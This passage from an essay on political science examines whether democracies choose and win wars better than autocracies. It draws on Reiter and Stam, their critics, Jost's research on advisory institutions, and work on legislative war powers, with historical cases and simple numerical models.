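Downes's most basic objection is that Reiter and Stam combine two theories. In one, voters judge a leader after the war and punish him for losing. In the other, which Reiter and Stam say they prefer, a leader wants public consent when he decides whether to go to war, and voters punish him for ignoring their wishes.

The two theories disagree whenever the popular choice is a bad one. If staying in office depends on public consent, a leader should be safe after losing a war the public wanted and at risk after winning one it opposed. Testing this would require measuring public opinion before the war rather than the win rate. Reiter also accepts that a public eager for war can push a reluctant leader into one. Downes objects that the theory allows so many routes to war that a defender can always switch to another when the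 evidence contradicts one.

Reiter answers that leaders want consent because they fear the consequences of failure. He cites George H. W. Bush, who recalled that the votes in Congress for the Gulf War in January 1991 relieved his worry about impeachment. The example connects the two theories, but if approval spreads the blame, it also lowers q. Halving the democrat's q to 0.4 reduces the lowest odds of winning he will accept from 65 percent to 50 percent.

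The case studies matter because only 16 of Reiter and Stam's 197 cases are of a democracy starting a war. Desch argues that six of the 16 are miscoded and that six of the other ten wars did not come about in the way the theory describes. He reports that removing five of these cases makes the link between a democracy starting a war and winning it statistically insignificant. Removing victories from such a small group will often have that effect, so his argument depends on whether he reads the individual wars correctly.

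### Poland's war with Soviet Russia, 1920

In April 1920 Poland invaded Ukraine with about 52,000 soldiers. The Red Army drove the Poles back almost to Warsaw, but the Poles recovered and won territory in the peace of 1921. Reiter and Stam count this as a war that a democracy started and won.

Desch disputes when the Polish-Soviet War started, how it turned out, and whether Poland was a democracy. He says most histories date the war to early 1919, after Soviet forces had moved into Wilno, a largely Polish city. Reiter replies that the earlier clashes were too small to count as a war. In one, 62 Polish soldiers captured about 80 Soviet ones. Desch also notes that Poland ended up with less land than the Soviets had offered in January 1920. Reiter answers that the offer was only for an armistice line, and that the Soviets were building up their forces and may not have wanted peace.

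The dispute over whether Poland was a democracy matters most for the selection effect. Poland had held competitive elections in January 1919, and its parliament, the Sejm, could dismiss ministers at any time. The Sejm's foreign affairs committee approved the alliance with Ukraine that preceded the invasion. But Józef Piłsudski, the head of state and commander of the army, ran the war, and he had not come to power through an election. Desch quotes historians who say that Piłsudski kept his plans to himself and that most of the Sejm had wanted peace in 1919.

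As the Red Army advanced in July 1920, Piłsudski twice offered to resign, and a new Council of National Defence refused both times. Reiter interprets the council as a cut in Piłsudski's authority after a failure, as the theory predicts, but Desch thinks the Sejm, Poland's parliament, gave up its role, since it ignored widespread calls to remove him.

Reiter makes the stronger case about who started the full-scale war. He shows that Piłsudski had some political support for it, but not that fear of losing office influenced his decision. Piłsudski offered to give up his post in the middle of the war and later declined a presidency he was almost certain to win, so his O in the formula was probably small.

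### Israel's wars of 1956, 1967 and 1982

Desch regards Israel as an especially good test of the theory because it had strong democratic institutions and started several wars. He argues that its leaders nevertheless made decisions about war in isolation from democratic politics, and that military censorship and the memory of the Holocaust helped them do so.

Israel's governments turned down several proposals to attack Egypt in 1955 and early 1956. In March 1955 David Ben-Gurion, then defence minister, wanted to seize Gaza, but the prime minister refused. After Ben-Gurion became prime minister, his cabinet rejected a plan to open the Straits of Tiran by force and, in January 1956, a preventive attack on Sinai. The cabinet approved an attack in October 1956, after Israel had obtained French weapons and secretly agreed with Britain and France to attack Egypt together.

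Reiter treats the refusals as evidence that the cabinet constrained Ben-Gurion. Desch replies that they taught Ben-Gurion to bypass the cabinet. Only ten civilians knew of the operation before 25 October, and Ben-Gurion brought it to the cabinet on 28 October, the night before the attack, when it was too late to stop. Reiter says the plan needed secrecy to work and that every opposition party except the Communists supported it.

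The timing fits the selection effect well, because Israel attacked only after its chances of winning had improved. It is weaker evidence for the value of consent, because although the cabinet could stop a war when Ben-Gurion consulted it early, he could choose when to consult it.

**The Six-Day War, 1967.** Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping in May 1967, and many Israelis feared annihilation. Israel's generals were confident of winning and pressed the prime minister, Levi Eshkol, to attack. He hesitated. Under pressure from his party, the newspapers and the public, he gave the defence ministry to Moshe Dayan, a hero of the 1956 war with Egypt. A few days later the cabinet voted 12–2 for war.

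In Desch's view, the army and its political allies frightened the public and then took control without an election. He quotes Eshkol's wife, Miriam, who called it "a real putsch". Reiter replies that the officers pressed Eshkol in private but did not try to seize power, and that Eshkol accepted Dayan because Dayan was popular.

In both accounts, public pressure pushed a cautious leader towards war. The 1967 war is therefore a poor example of voters restraining their government, though Israel's leaders did expect to win. The case also cannot separate caution caused by democracy from the caution any leader might show, since an autocrat with equally confident generals and the same fear of waiting might have attacked too.

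**Lebanon, 1982.** Ariel Sharon, Israel's defence minister, wanted to drive the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) out of Lebanon, weaken Syria and help install a friendly government in Beirut. The cabinet opposed his plan in December 1981. On 10 May 1982 it approved a smaller version 11–7, but the prime minister, Menachem Begin, thought the majority too narrow and did not act. On 3 June, gunmen from a Palestinian faction hostile to the PLO shot Israel's ambassador in London. The cabinet then voted 14–2 for an advance of 40 kilometres that would avoid a fight with Syria.

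The army went much further, as far as Beirut. Desch calls this the most damaging case for the theory, because Sharon presented one plan to the cabinet and carried out another. Reiter points out that the cabinet approved the main steps as they came up, including a move towards the Beirut–Damascus road and an attack on Syrian missile batteries. According to Desch's sources, however, the cabinet often approved moves that were already under way.

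Begin's refusal to act on an 11–7 vote is some of the best evidence in these cases that an elected leader wanted political cover before starting a war. The shooting in London raised the number of ministers who would vote for the war but had no effect on Israel's chances of winning, so waiting for broad support delayed the invasion without testing whether it would succeed. In a June poll, 77 percent of Israelis thought the war was definitely justified and another 16 percent thought it was justified with reservations. Support fell as the occupation dragged on, and Sharon later lost the defence ministry.

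### Johnson and Vietnam

Downes chose the American escalation in Vietnam as a case because President Lyndon Johnson went to war although he and his advisers thought victory unlikely. Reiter calls the odds moderate, but accepts that Johnson was not confident of winning. He also questions whether the United States started the war, since its bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965 followed an attack on American troops at Pleiku by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. Downes replies that Johnson had already decided on 1 December 1964 to carry out a sustained bombing campaign and was waiting for an occasion to begin it.

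Reiter's main defence is that the public understood the odds and thought the stakes justified the war. In a December 1964 poll, 58 percent wanted to stand by South Vietnam or bomb the North, and 20 percent wanted to negotiate and leave. In August 1965, only 14 percent expected the war to end in an American victory. Reiter argues that a war can be worth fighting at moderate odds if enough is at stake, which in the formula means a larger G or D.

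Downes answers that polls before the bombing were mixed, and that polls after it are unreliable because people often rally behind a president at war. Johnson also hid much of what he was doing. In July 1965 he announced that he was sending 50,000 more troops, though he had approved 100,000, and he denied that this was a change of policy. If he had been sure that the public would consent to a long war with poor odds, he would have had less reason to hide the escalation.

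Vice-President Hubert Humphrey gave Johnson almost exactly the warning that the selection effect predicts. In a memo of 17 February 1965, he advised cutting the American commitment in Vietnam, arguing that political opposition would grow steadily if the United States got stuck there. Johnson responded by shutting him out of decisions on the war.

Johnson had political reasons for escalating. He feared that abandoning South Vietnam would lead his opponents, including some in his own party, to attack him and wreck the Great Society, his programme of social reform. Reiter counts this as support for the theory because domestic politics influenced the decision. But according to the theory, domestic politics keeps elected leaders out of wars they doubt they can win, and in this case it pushed Johnson further into one.

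Saunders helps explain why. Johnson had just won the 1964 election by a landslide, and most voters knew little about Vietnam. His immediate problem was elites who could obstruct his legislation. If he withdrew, they could punish him within months, whereas voters could not punish him for a failed war until 1968. By then the war had become so unpopular that he gave up running for re-election.

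## What leaders are told before and during a war

A leader who refuses to fight at poor odds still has to learn the odds. Soldiers, diplomats and spies collect information, their agencies turn it into reports, and advisers pass some of the reports to the leader, who may not believe them. In a democracy, some of the information also reaches legislators, journalists and voters, who can question the case for war. At each step, someone can omit or change facts.

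Reiter and Stam expect democratic leaders to be better informed than autocrats, for two reasons. One is the "marketplace of ideas," in which anyone may challenge a claim, so weak claims should lose support before a government acts on them. The other is promotion by merit, because an officer who owes his post to his ability can report a problem with less risk to his career. They contrasted George H. W. Bush with Stalin in an article for the political science website Good Authority, about four weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. General Colin Powell told Bush in 1990 that defeating Iraq would take a massive effort, and he got the forces he asked for. Stalin learned how hard a winter campaign in Finland would be only after he attacked in 1939.

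### Why subordinates hide bad news

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the ruler's side of this problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can tell how much support he has, because they all claim to support him. He has the same trouble learning about his army. A general who reports that the troops are not ready may lose his job at once, while one who keeps quiet is in trouble only if the war happens and goes badly.

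Suppose a leader has 100 opportunities for war, half of them winnable. His experts judge each one correctly 80 percent of the time, and he follows their advice. If they report honestly, he will fight 50 wars and win 40, or 80 percent. If they are afraid of him and report half of their unfavourable findings as favourable, he will fight 75 wars and win 45, or 60 percent.

In the earlier calculation, neither the democrat nor the autocrat who risked death after a defeat would fight with less than a 65 percent chance of winning. But if frightened advisers led that autocrat to believe his chance was 80 percent when it was really 60, he would go to war despite his fear of defeat.

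In ChinaTalk's 2025 interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, the political scientist Tyler Jost doubts that leaders are good at discounting what frightened officials tell them, because people enjoy good news and rarely question reports that confirm their beliefs. Discounting also would not recover the missing facts. The leader in the example might work out that 30 of the 75 recommended wars were mistakes, but he would not know which ones.

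Frightened officials also try to find out what the leader thinks and then look for evidence that supports it, Jost told ChinaTalk. If that fails, they write something so bland that no outcome can discredit it. Officials chosen for loyalty are especially likely to do this, because they have no reputation for competence to protect them when they disagree with the leader.

### Three ways to organise advice

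Elected leaders can have frightened or excluded advisers too. In *Bureaucracies at War*, Jost (2024) therefore looks beyond the difference between democracy and autocracy to what he calls national security institutions, the formal and informal rules that connect a leader to the defence, foreign affairs and intelligence agencies. These rules determine who attends meetings, who can send the leader a report, and whether the agencies see one another's evidence.

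| Type of institution | How information moves | What tends to go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Agencies advise the leader and can check each other's evidence | Least, according to the theory | China in 1962 |
| Siloed | Each agency reports to the leader, but they share little with each other | False reports reach the leader unchallenged | Pakistan in 1999 |
| Fragmented | The leader decides without regular advice from the agencies | Facts known inside the government never reach him | China in 1969 |

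*Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro 2025), a review of the book, notes that Jost also defines a "dictatorial" type but spends little time on it because it is rare.

The invented example shows why it helps to let agencies check each other. If a rival agency could see the military's evidence and exposed four in five of the altered findings, the leader would fight 55 wars instead of 75 and win 41 of them, or about 75 percent. He would get most of the benefit of honest advisers even if no one became braver.

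Pakistan lacked that check in 1999. Diplomats, military officers and intelligence officials could regularly reach the prime minister through a cabinet committee, but they had few ways to compare what they knew at lower levels. Nawaz Sharif, the elected prime minister, approved an operation to seize the Kargil heights in Indian-held Kashmir, expecting little diplomatic reaction. According to Jost, Pakistan's diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate it.

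Leaders often choose these worse arrangements deliberately. Officials who are well informed and used to arguing with each other give better advice, but they are better placed to embarrass the leader, obstruct his plans or help remove him. A leader who does not fear his officials can accept integrated institutions at little risk, but for one who does, the choice depends on how much he needs to know. If his survival depends on domestic issues, he can do without the agencies' advice and shut them out, which fragments the system. If he faces serious threats from abroad, he is more likely to have them report to him but keep them apart from each other.

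This trade-off complicates the argument that accountability makes leaders careful. A leader whom officials can punish has a reason to avoid failure, but also a reason to keep those officials out of the decision. Khrushchev's colleagues could remove him, yet Jost points out that for much of his time in power, neither the foreign ministry nor the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, sat on his main advisory bodies.

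### China in 1962 and 1969

China under Mao Zedong is Jost's most useful case because the leader and the regime stayed the same while the institutions changed.

In the spring of 1962, the famine and economic collapse caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward persuaded Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, that he might be able to invade the mainland and set off a revolt. Chinese intelligence noticed his preparations early. Mao called meetings of the party leadership and the military command. The foreign ministry also took part, and the discussion was fairly candid.

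Chinese diplomats suspected that Chiang was acting without American support. China mobilised troops publicly to show that it was ready, and its ambassador in Warsaw asked his American counterpart what Washington intended. Kennedy personally approved the reply, which made clear that the United States was not behind an invasion. The Chinese cable reporting the reply went to the senior party leaders, the foreign ministry, the military command and the intelligence service. Mao had used force in earlier crises over Taiwan, but this time he held back.

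Over the next few years, Mao came to doubt that the party would stay revolutionary after his death. He made decisions in smaller groups and then, starting in 1966, attacked the bureaucracy in the Cultural Revolution. By 1969 he was worried about a Soviet attack and decided a show of force would make Moscow back down. That March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet force on the border.

The Soviet Union instead escalated the fighting there, opened another front in the west by August and was making veiled nuclear threats by autumn. Jost told ChinaTalk that Soviet records from before the ambush contain no sign of a planned attack, so Mao helped create the danger he feared. Jost writes that Chinese diplomats had privately questioned how serious the threat was, but that the institutions that might have carried their doubts to Mao no longer worked.

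The comparison is good evidence that the same autocrat can be well or badly informed, but weaker evidence that information alone explains the different results. In 1962 Mao was responding to Chiang's plan, and the United States could restrain Chiang. In 1969 Mao struck first at the Soviet Union, a superpower that nobody else could restrain, and he had also become more suspicious and radical.

Chinese leaders were still poorly informed after one-man rule ended. Deng Xiaoping invaded Vietnam in 1979 to "teach a lesson" to its government, which had invaded Cambodia and moved closer to the Soviet Union. He learned how weak the Chinese army was only about a month beforehand, mostly through informal conversations, because people were afraid to speak openly in formal meetings. By then he had committed himself politically. Jost told ChinaTalk that the debate before the war was shallow, with no discussion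 of what Vietnam would conclude if the Chinese army performed badly. The army took its objectives, but so slowly and with so many casualties that China looked weak.

*The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) finds a similar failure of communication in 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane. In a lecture on the same cases, *Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in Chinese Foreign Policy* (2021), Jost argues that China's past miscalculations came from how leaders dealt with their advisers, rather than from a lack of political accountability. He is responding to the common worry that China will blunder because Xi Jinping has weakened collective leadership.

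### Elected leaders who cut out their advisers

India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru faced elections, a parliament and a free press. In 1961 he began putting military outposts in territory that China also claimed, partly because he thought China was unlikely to retaliate. His defence advisers feared that India couldn't hold the outposts, according to Jost, but Nehru distrusted the defence establishment and gave it little influence. China attacked in 1962 and won. The war is one of the three democratic defeats that remain in Desch's recount.

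The same arrangements affected what India told its enemies. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost, 2025) studies India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965, before and after it reformed its institutions. It finds that a government's messages abroad become less clear when officials share little information and nobody oversees them properly. The same problems can therefore lead a leader both to misread an enemy and to confuse him.

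U.S. President Lyndon Johnson inherited a working National Security Council but moved the important discussions to a small "Tuesday Luncheon". He thought council meetings leaked "like a sieve" and believed hostile officials would use the leaks to damage the Great Society. ChinaTalk lists George Ball at the State Department and Chester Cooper on the council's staff among the doubters he kept at a distance. Officials had also run several war games that predicted bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency.

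In Downes's account of the same war, however, Johnson already thought victory unlikely. If so, a lack of warning does not explain why he escalated. Humphrey's memo reached him, and he punished Humphrey for it. Vietnam is therefore a better example of a leader avoiding unwelcome advice than of one who didn't know the risks. Better institutions might have given Johnson more alternatives, but they would not have removed his political reasons for fighting.

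### Design against regime type

Cases like these are easy to find after a war fails, since somebody in a large government has usually warned against it. A proper test also has to include the successes, even those that officials wrongly opposed. Jost therefore collected data on the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and compared how the countries did in international crises, which include confrontations that never became wars.

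By Jost's count, states failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the crises they started after the Second World War. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start a crisis and fail in it than states with siloed or fragmented ones. Mastro considers the most important result to be that institutional design predicts how states perform in crises better than regime type does.

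Researchers can separate the effects of institutions from those of regime type because institutions change more often than regimes. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another, most of them years after taking office. Some democracies also have fragmented institutions, and some dictatorships have integrated ones.

*Decision by Design* (Jost 2018), an earlier version of the research, covered 857 advisory and coordinating bodies and 5,339 leaders, ministers and intelligence advisers up to 2012. It found that states with stronger institutions had fewer crises of any kind. Having fewer crises is different from failing less often in the crises a state starts, but both results are consistent with better-informed leaders avoiding some bad confrontations.

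Two problems make it hard to attribute better crisis outcomes to the institutions alone. Leaders choose these institutions, so a leader who feels insecure may both exclude his advisers and start risky crises for domestic reasons. Allies of the United States are also more likely to have integrated institutions, and they may do better in crises because of American help.

Even if institutional design is a better predictor than regime type, democracy may still help by making good designs safer for leaders to adopt. Jost told ChinaTalk that autocracy creates more opportunities for bad institutions, partly because elected leaders have less to fear after they leave office. If autocrats are more likely to shut out their officials, then autocracy is a cause of the failures that follow, and a model that holds institutions constant will leave out that part of its effect.

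Mastro's more basic criticism is that officials have incomplete evidence before a war and interpret it differently, so it is often clear only afterwards which of them was right. This makes it harder to conclude from the case studies that leaders could have avoided their mistakes by using information their officials already had. She cites Erik Gartzke's argument that war involves too many variables for any leader or bureaucracy to take into account. Even honest and competent officials may be as ignorant as the leader.

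Leaders can also miscalculate when they have good information. Robert Jervis showed that decision-makers tend to fit new facts into what they already believe. Keren Yarhi-Milo found that leaders rely heavily on vivid personal impressions, such as how a rival behaved in a meeting, while intelligence agencies concentrate on the kinds of evidence they specialise in, usually military capabilities. Mastro adds that crises leave little time, and that the theory does not specify which institutions gather information fastest or how much is enough. These objections suggest that reorganising the advisers will prevent only some miscalculations, but they do not contradict the statistical pattern.

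### Russia's plan for Ukraine

On 21 February 2022, three days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian television broadcast a meeting of Vladimir Putin's Security Council. Officials stood up one by one to support recognising two separatist regions of Ukraine as independent. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin became so flustered that he endorsed annexing the regions, which was not under discussion.

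The real decision seems to have involved very few people. The *Financial Times* later reported that Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found that the planners had hidden the plan from most of the armed forces until the last days before the invasion and had expected to take control of the country in about ten days.

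In Good Authority, Reiter and Stam blamed yes-men. They wrote that the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had promised a rapid victory, and that generals and the intelligence chief had reportedly failed to tell Putin that years of military reform had achieved little. By then Russia had reportedly lost between 7,000 and 15,000 soldiers and more than 1,500 vehicles.

In Jost's terms, this looks like a fragmented system. The foreign ministry could not question the plan's political assumptions, and most commanders could not point out its practical problems, because they did not know it existed.

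Reiter and Stam also suggest that Putin felt able to take the risk because he had crushed the opposition and the independent press. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation that yes-men misinformed him. If Putin expected to win within days, he did not think he was taking a large risk, and even a leader who feared losing office might have made the same choice. Accounts of the planning more directly support the view that he was badly informed than the view that he knowingly accepted poor odds.

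But fear of Putin cannot explain the whole mistake. Many observers, including some in countries with a free press, also overestimated the Russian army and expected Ukraine to do far worse than it did. Only the Russian government acted on the mistake without giving the people most likely to notice it a chance to object.

### The debate before the Iraq war

The United States had a long public debate before it invaded Iraq in March 2003. James Baker and Brent Scowcroft, who had both held senior posts under the president's father, publicly questioned invading in the summer of 2002. The White House waited until September to begin its campaign for public support (Katz 2017, *When Democracies Choose War*). Its chief of staff, Andrew Card, explained the timing to a reporter by saying, "You don't introduce new products in August."

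The campaign worked even though its central claim was wrong. Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. A classified intelligence estimate of October 2002 had recorded doubts within the government. State Department analysts did not think the evidence showed a revived nuclear programme, and Energy Department specialists thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably not for enriching uranium. A public version released the same week left out many of the caveats.

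Chaim Kaufmann argued in 2004 that this was a failure of the marketplace of ideas. The administration controlled the intelligence and could choose what to release. The president also had more authority on foreign policy than his critics, and the shock of the 11 September 2001 attacks made people more willing to believe in an extreme threat. The press, independent experts and the opposition party could have corrected the exaggerations but did not do so effectively.

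Katz helps explain why these groups' silence matters. Most citizens know little about foreign affairs, and public opinion becomes active mainly when prominent people openly dispute the reasons for a war. Free speech guarantees very little by itself, because someone with standing also has to know the facts and be willing to use them.

Reiter and Stam list Iraq among the exceptions in their article for Good Authority. They argue that democracies usually make foreign policy mistakes when they behave more like autocracies and stifle debate inside the government, as before the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. This describes some failures reasonably well, but the theory could become impossible to disprove if every badly informed democracy counts as acting like an autocracy. In 2002 the press was free and Congress debated and voted on Iraq, so the institutions that were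 supposed to produce better information were all present.

The invasion of Iraq also shows that a win-loss record is a poor measure of how good leaders' information was. American leaders judged correctly that they would beat Iraq's army, but their reasons for thinking the war necessary were wrong, and they badly underestimated how hard the occupation would be. The standard list of interstate wars includes the invasion but not the occupation, so a study of war outcomes would treat the war as well chosen.

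### Deception and secrecy

Leaders who need consent for a war have more reason to mislead people about it than autocrats who need nobody's approval. John Schuessler argues that elected leaders are most tempted to deceive when they expect a difficult war and strong opposition at home, since an easy victory is simpler to justify honestly.

One of Schuessler's main cases is Franklin Roosevelt in 1941. That September, Roosevelt told Americans that a German submarine had fired first on the destroyer *Greer*. He left out that the *Greer* had been tracking the submarine for hours and reporting its position to a British aircraft, which had attacked the submarine. Schuessler thinks such deception can serve the national interest when the public is slow to recognise a real danger. Even if he is right about Roosevelt, the case is a problem for the argument that consent improves decisions, because the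 public was judging a misleading account.

Reiter replied in 2012 that elected leaders have good reason not to deceive, since a free press and political rivals may expose them and voters may then punish them. The threat is real, but exposure often comes too late to stop a war. George W. Bush won re-election in November 2004 even though American inspectors had already reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. This is an imperfect test of Reiter's argument, because many officials sincerely believed the weapons existed, and voters may forgive an error more readily than a lie.

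Secrecy makes deception easier, but governments also have honest reasons for it. A surprise attack fails if the enemy reads about it first, and publishing evidence can reveal who supplied it. But outsiders cannot test a claim when the evidence for it is secret. In Good Authority, Reiter and Stam accept that democracies do worse when they work in secret. They cite American covert action during the Cold War and intelligence about the insurgencies in Vietnam and Afghanistan that the government kept from the public.

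A free press can even reduce debate inside the government. Johnson excluded officials from discussions because he expected them to leak their objections to the newspapers. In 1962, Chinese newspapers could not discuss the crisis freely, so Mao could let his diplomats and generals argue about it in private without this worry. In either kind of regime, integrated institutions can therefore give a leader some of the benefits of debate while keeping his plans secret. But they don't let the public check whether his case for war is true, and he can stop inviting officials to meetings if he dislikes what they say.

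## Legislative approval, veto points and the speed of decision

A leader can shut out his own officials more easily than he can bypass a legislature whose approval the law requires. Constitutions and statutes record which leaders need that approval, so researchers can test the effect of this constraint separately from that of elections. They find that states requiring legislative approval tend to go to war less often. The evidence that these states also win a larger share of their conflicts is much weaker.

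### Why more veto players make policy harder to change

Tsebelis argues that each veto player accepts only changes they prefer to the status quo, so a new policy has to fall where all the players' acceptable ranges overlap.

Adding a veto player can narrow the range of policies that can pass or leave it unchanged, but cannot widen it. Suppose a country has 2,000 troops abroad, the president wants 8,000 and the legislature wants 4,000. The legislature will accept any number from 2,000 to 6,000, since these are all at least as close to 4,000 as the current number is, so the president cannot get 8,000. Adding a second chamber that wants 6,000 would make no difference, because it would accept everything the legislature accepts, but one that wants 1,000 would block any increase.

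This applies to both good and bad changes. In a hypothetical case, a leader proposes 100 wars, half of them worth fighting. Each approving body judges independently and passes 90 percent of the worthwhile wars and 50 percent of the mistaken ones.

| Bodies that must approve | Worthwhile wars fought | Mistaken wars fought | Share worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| One | 45 | 25 | 64% |
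| Two | 41 | 13 | 76% |
| Three | 36 | 6 | 85% |

Three bodies prevent 44 mistakes but also block 14 wars that the country should have fought. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to fight a bad war than to miss a necessary one. The benefit also depends on the bodies judging independently. If the same party controls two chambers and both rely on the leader's evidence, the second chamber will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

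Once a war begins, fighting becomes the status quo, and the same veto points make it harder to stop. The US Congress can force a president to end a war only by passing a law, which he can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Starting a war legally requires a majority in Congress, but a president who starts one without its approval may be able to continue it with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

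Minnich argues in *Are Some Democracies More Dangerous Than Others?* that the effect of veto players depends on whether they work in a collective or a competitive setting, so counting them is not enough. Parties that share a cabinet, for example, have different reasons to agree than a president and a hostile legislature do.

### What a week of delay is worth

Deliberation takes time, and its value depends on how quickly it exposes mistakes and how much the delay costs. Suppose a wrong decision costs 100. Its probability is 0.3 today and falls by a factor of e^(-0.2), or about 18 percent, with each week of deliberation. If each week of delay costs c, the expected cost of waiting t weeks is

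30e^(-0.2t) + ct

Deliberation helps most in the first week. It initially reduces the expected loss from error at a rate of 6 a week, but this rate falls as the remaining doubts get harder to resolve. The best time to stop is when the rate equals c, the weekly loss from delay, which happens after t = 5 ln(6/c) weeks.

| Cost of each week's delay | Best wait | Expected cost at the best wait | Expected cost of deciding at once |
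|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 weeks | 14.0 | 30 |
| 2 | 5.5 weeks | 21.0 | 30 |
| 4 | 2.0 weeks | 28.1 | 30 |
| 6 | None | 30.0 | 30 |

A legislature's debate can be useful even if it isn't the ideal length. If each week of delay adds 2 to the total loss, any wait of up to about 14 weeks is better than deciding at once. If each week adds 6, even a 5.5-week debate raises the total loss from 30 to 43. A government deciding whether to delay an AI release faces the same trade-off.

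Waiting can be pointless when deliberation is poor, even if delay does little harm. If the chance of error fell by only about 5 percent a week, because legislators saw no secret evidence or voted on party lines, waiting would initially gain 1.5 a week. If delay also lost 2 a week, the leader should decide immediately.

Supporters of executive control expect delay to do serious harm. *War and Constitutional Design* (Ginsburg, 2014) summarizes their arguments that only an executive can act quickly and decisively, that voters hold the president responsible for foreign policy and so should let him make it, and that a legislature can always cut off the money for a war it dislikes. Ginsburg replies to the last argument that cutting off funds comes too late. Once troops are in the field, legislators face sunk costs and a choice between bad options, and the US Congress has a very poor record of ending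 wars this way.

Legislatures can also act quickly. Congress authorised force within a week of the attacks of 11 September 2001, several weeks before large numbers of American troops arrived in Afghanistan. The invasion of Iraq came months after Congress voted for it, because the president chose to seek approval from the United Nations as well.

Some constitutions are designed to avoid the trade-off. Ginsburg cites the Maldives' 2008 constitution, which lets the president deploy troops first but requires him to submit the decision to parliament without delay. Parliament may revoke the decision at any time. The president can therefore act quickly in an emergency, but parliament judges the deployment after it has become the status quo.

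### Six months for Ukraine

American aid to Ukraine shows how long a veto point can delay a decision. On 20 October 2023, President Joe Biden asked Congress for a package that included about $61 billion related to Ukraine. Many House Republicans wanted tighter control of the Mexican border in return. The Senate passed its own version in February 2024, but Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, did not allow a vote on the aid until 20 April, when it passed by 311 to 112. Biden signed it four days later.

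During those six months, Ukraine ran short of shells and air-defence missiles. Its troops withdrew from the town of Avdiivka in February. In April, General Christopher Cavoli, the American commander in Europe, told Congress that Russia was firing about five shells for each Ukrainian one and that the ratio would soon be ten to one. Ukraine was also short of soldiers and fortifications, so the delay does not account for all of its losses that winter.

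The long wait did little to improve the decision. Congress turned some of the economic aid into a loan but approved almost the same total Biden had requested. The size of the final majority suggests that the aid could have passed much earlier. It was delayed because the Speaker controls what the House votes on, and because members were using the bill to bargain over the border. In the example above, a 26-week wait with a loss of 2 a week brings the total to 52, far worse than deciding at once.

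### Constitutions that give legislatures a role

Ginsburg tested whether formal war powers affect how often states fight. He used constitutions written since 1789 and a list of military disputes from 1816 to 2001, which includes threats and clashes as well as wars. He compared pairs of states year by year, keeping only pairs that were neighbours or included a great power, which gave about 206,000 observations. His models controlled for relative strength, alliances, shared borders and whether both states were democracies.

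The odds of war were about 44 percent lower if the potential initiator's constitution gave its legislature a role in declaring or approving war, or in supervising the commander-in-chief. They were about 58 percent lower if the other state's constitution did so. For lesser uses of force, the odds were 21 and 30 percent lower, respectively.

Requiring the legislature itself to declare war had little effect on the number of conflicts, while requiring it to approve the executive's declaration or the commander's actions was associated with fewer. Formal declarations of war have become rare, so power over them may give a legislature few chances to refuse war.

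The restraint also appeared in dictatorships. A legislative role in the initiating state lowered the odds of war by 47 percent among dictatorships and 36 percent among democracies, although only the first result was statistically significant. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it does not show that legislatures restrain dictators more. But the result supports treating constraint separately from elections.

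Ginsburg found no significant effect of legislative war powers in presidential democracies, which is surprising because a president is more likely than a prime minister to face a hostile legislature. The effect was strongest in semi-presidential democracies, where an elected president shares power with a government that answers to parliament. His sample of regime types is small, so this result does not show that a president's need for approval makes no difference.

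If legislatures filter out bad wars, the states that have them should win more of their conflicts. Ginsburg instead reports that legislative involvement goes with stalemate and defeat. His own coefficients support only the stalemate part of this. For two equally strong states, they convert to these probabilities:

| Outcome of a dispute | Initiator's legislature has no role | Initiator's legislature has a role |
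|---|---|---|
| Initiator wins | 18% | 14% |
| Target wins | 10% | 7% |
| Stalemate | 58% | 63% |

Initiators and their opponents both win less often when the legislature has a role. Excluding draws, the initiator wins about 64 percent of the time without a legislative role and 66 percent with one. On these figures, legislatures produce more draws but hardly change who wins otherwise. How researchers treat draws therefore matters as much here as in the general record of democracies.

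Ginsburg suggests that draws are common because legislatures help both sides judge their chances and settle the easy cases, so they fight only the close contests. He also suggests that a legislature which has voted for a conflict finds it hard to admit failure. Both explanations are plausible, but his test cannot distinguish between them. It controls only for relative strength, and most of the disputes in it never became wars, so it provides little evidence about how legislatures affect the fighting.

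Another difficulty is that countries may choose their constitutions to suit their circumstances. A safe country can tolerate slow decisions and would fight few wars anyway. Ginsburg looked for a statistical way to remove this problem but had not found one. Constitutions with no provision on war powers were associated with 47 percent lower odds of war, about the same reduction as for constitutions that give the legislature a role. Many constitutions without such a provision belong to parliamentary systems, where the legislature can already dismiss the government, but the result is still a reason not to attribute too much to the written rule.

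### Safe countries and strong parliaments

Researchers disagree about whether safety leads countries to give parliaments these powers. In his survey of constitutions, Ginsburg found that the best predictor of a legislative role was whether the country's first constitution had included one. Recent conflict, great-power status and the number of allies had no significant effect.

Peters and Wagner (2010), in *External Threat and Democratic Institutions*, reached a different result with data on actual practice. They studied 49 established democracies from 1989 to 2004 and recorded whether the government needed parliament's approval before sending troops on a mission. Approval was required in 209 of the yearly observations, not required in 356 and unclear in 51. Countries facing greater threats, measured by their military disputes and defence spending, were less likely to give parliament a veto.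 So were countries influenced by the British doctrine of royal prerogative, under which the executive decides on war. Presidential systems were no more likely than parliamentary ones to have the veto.

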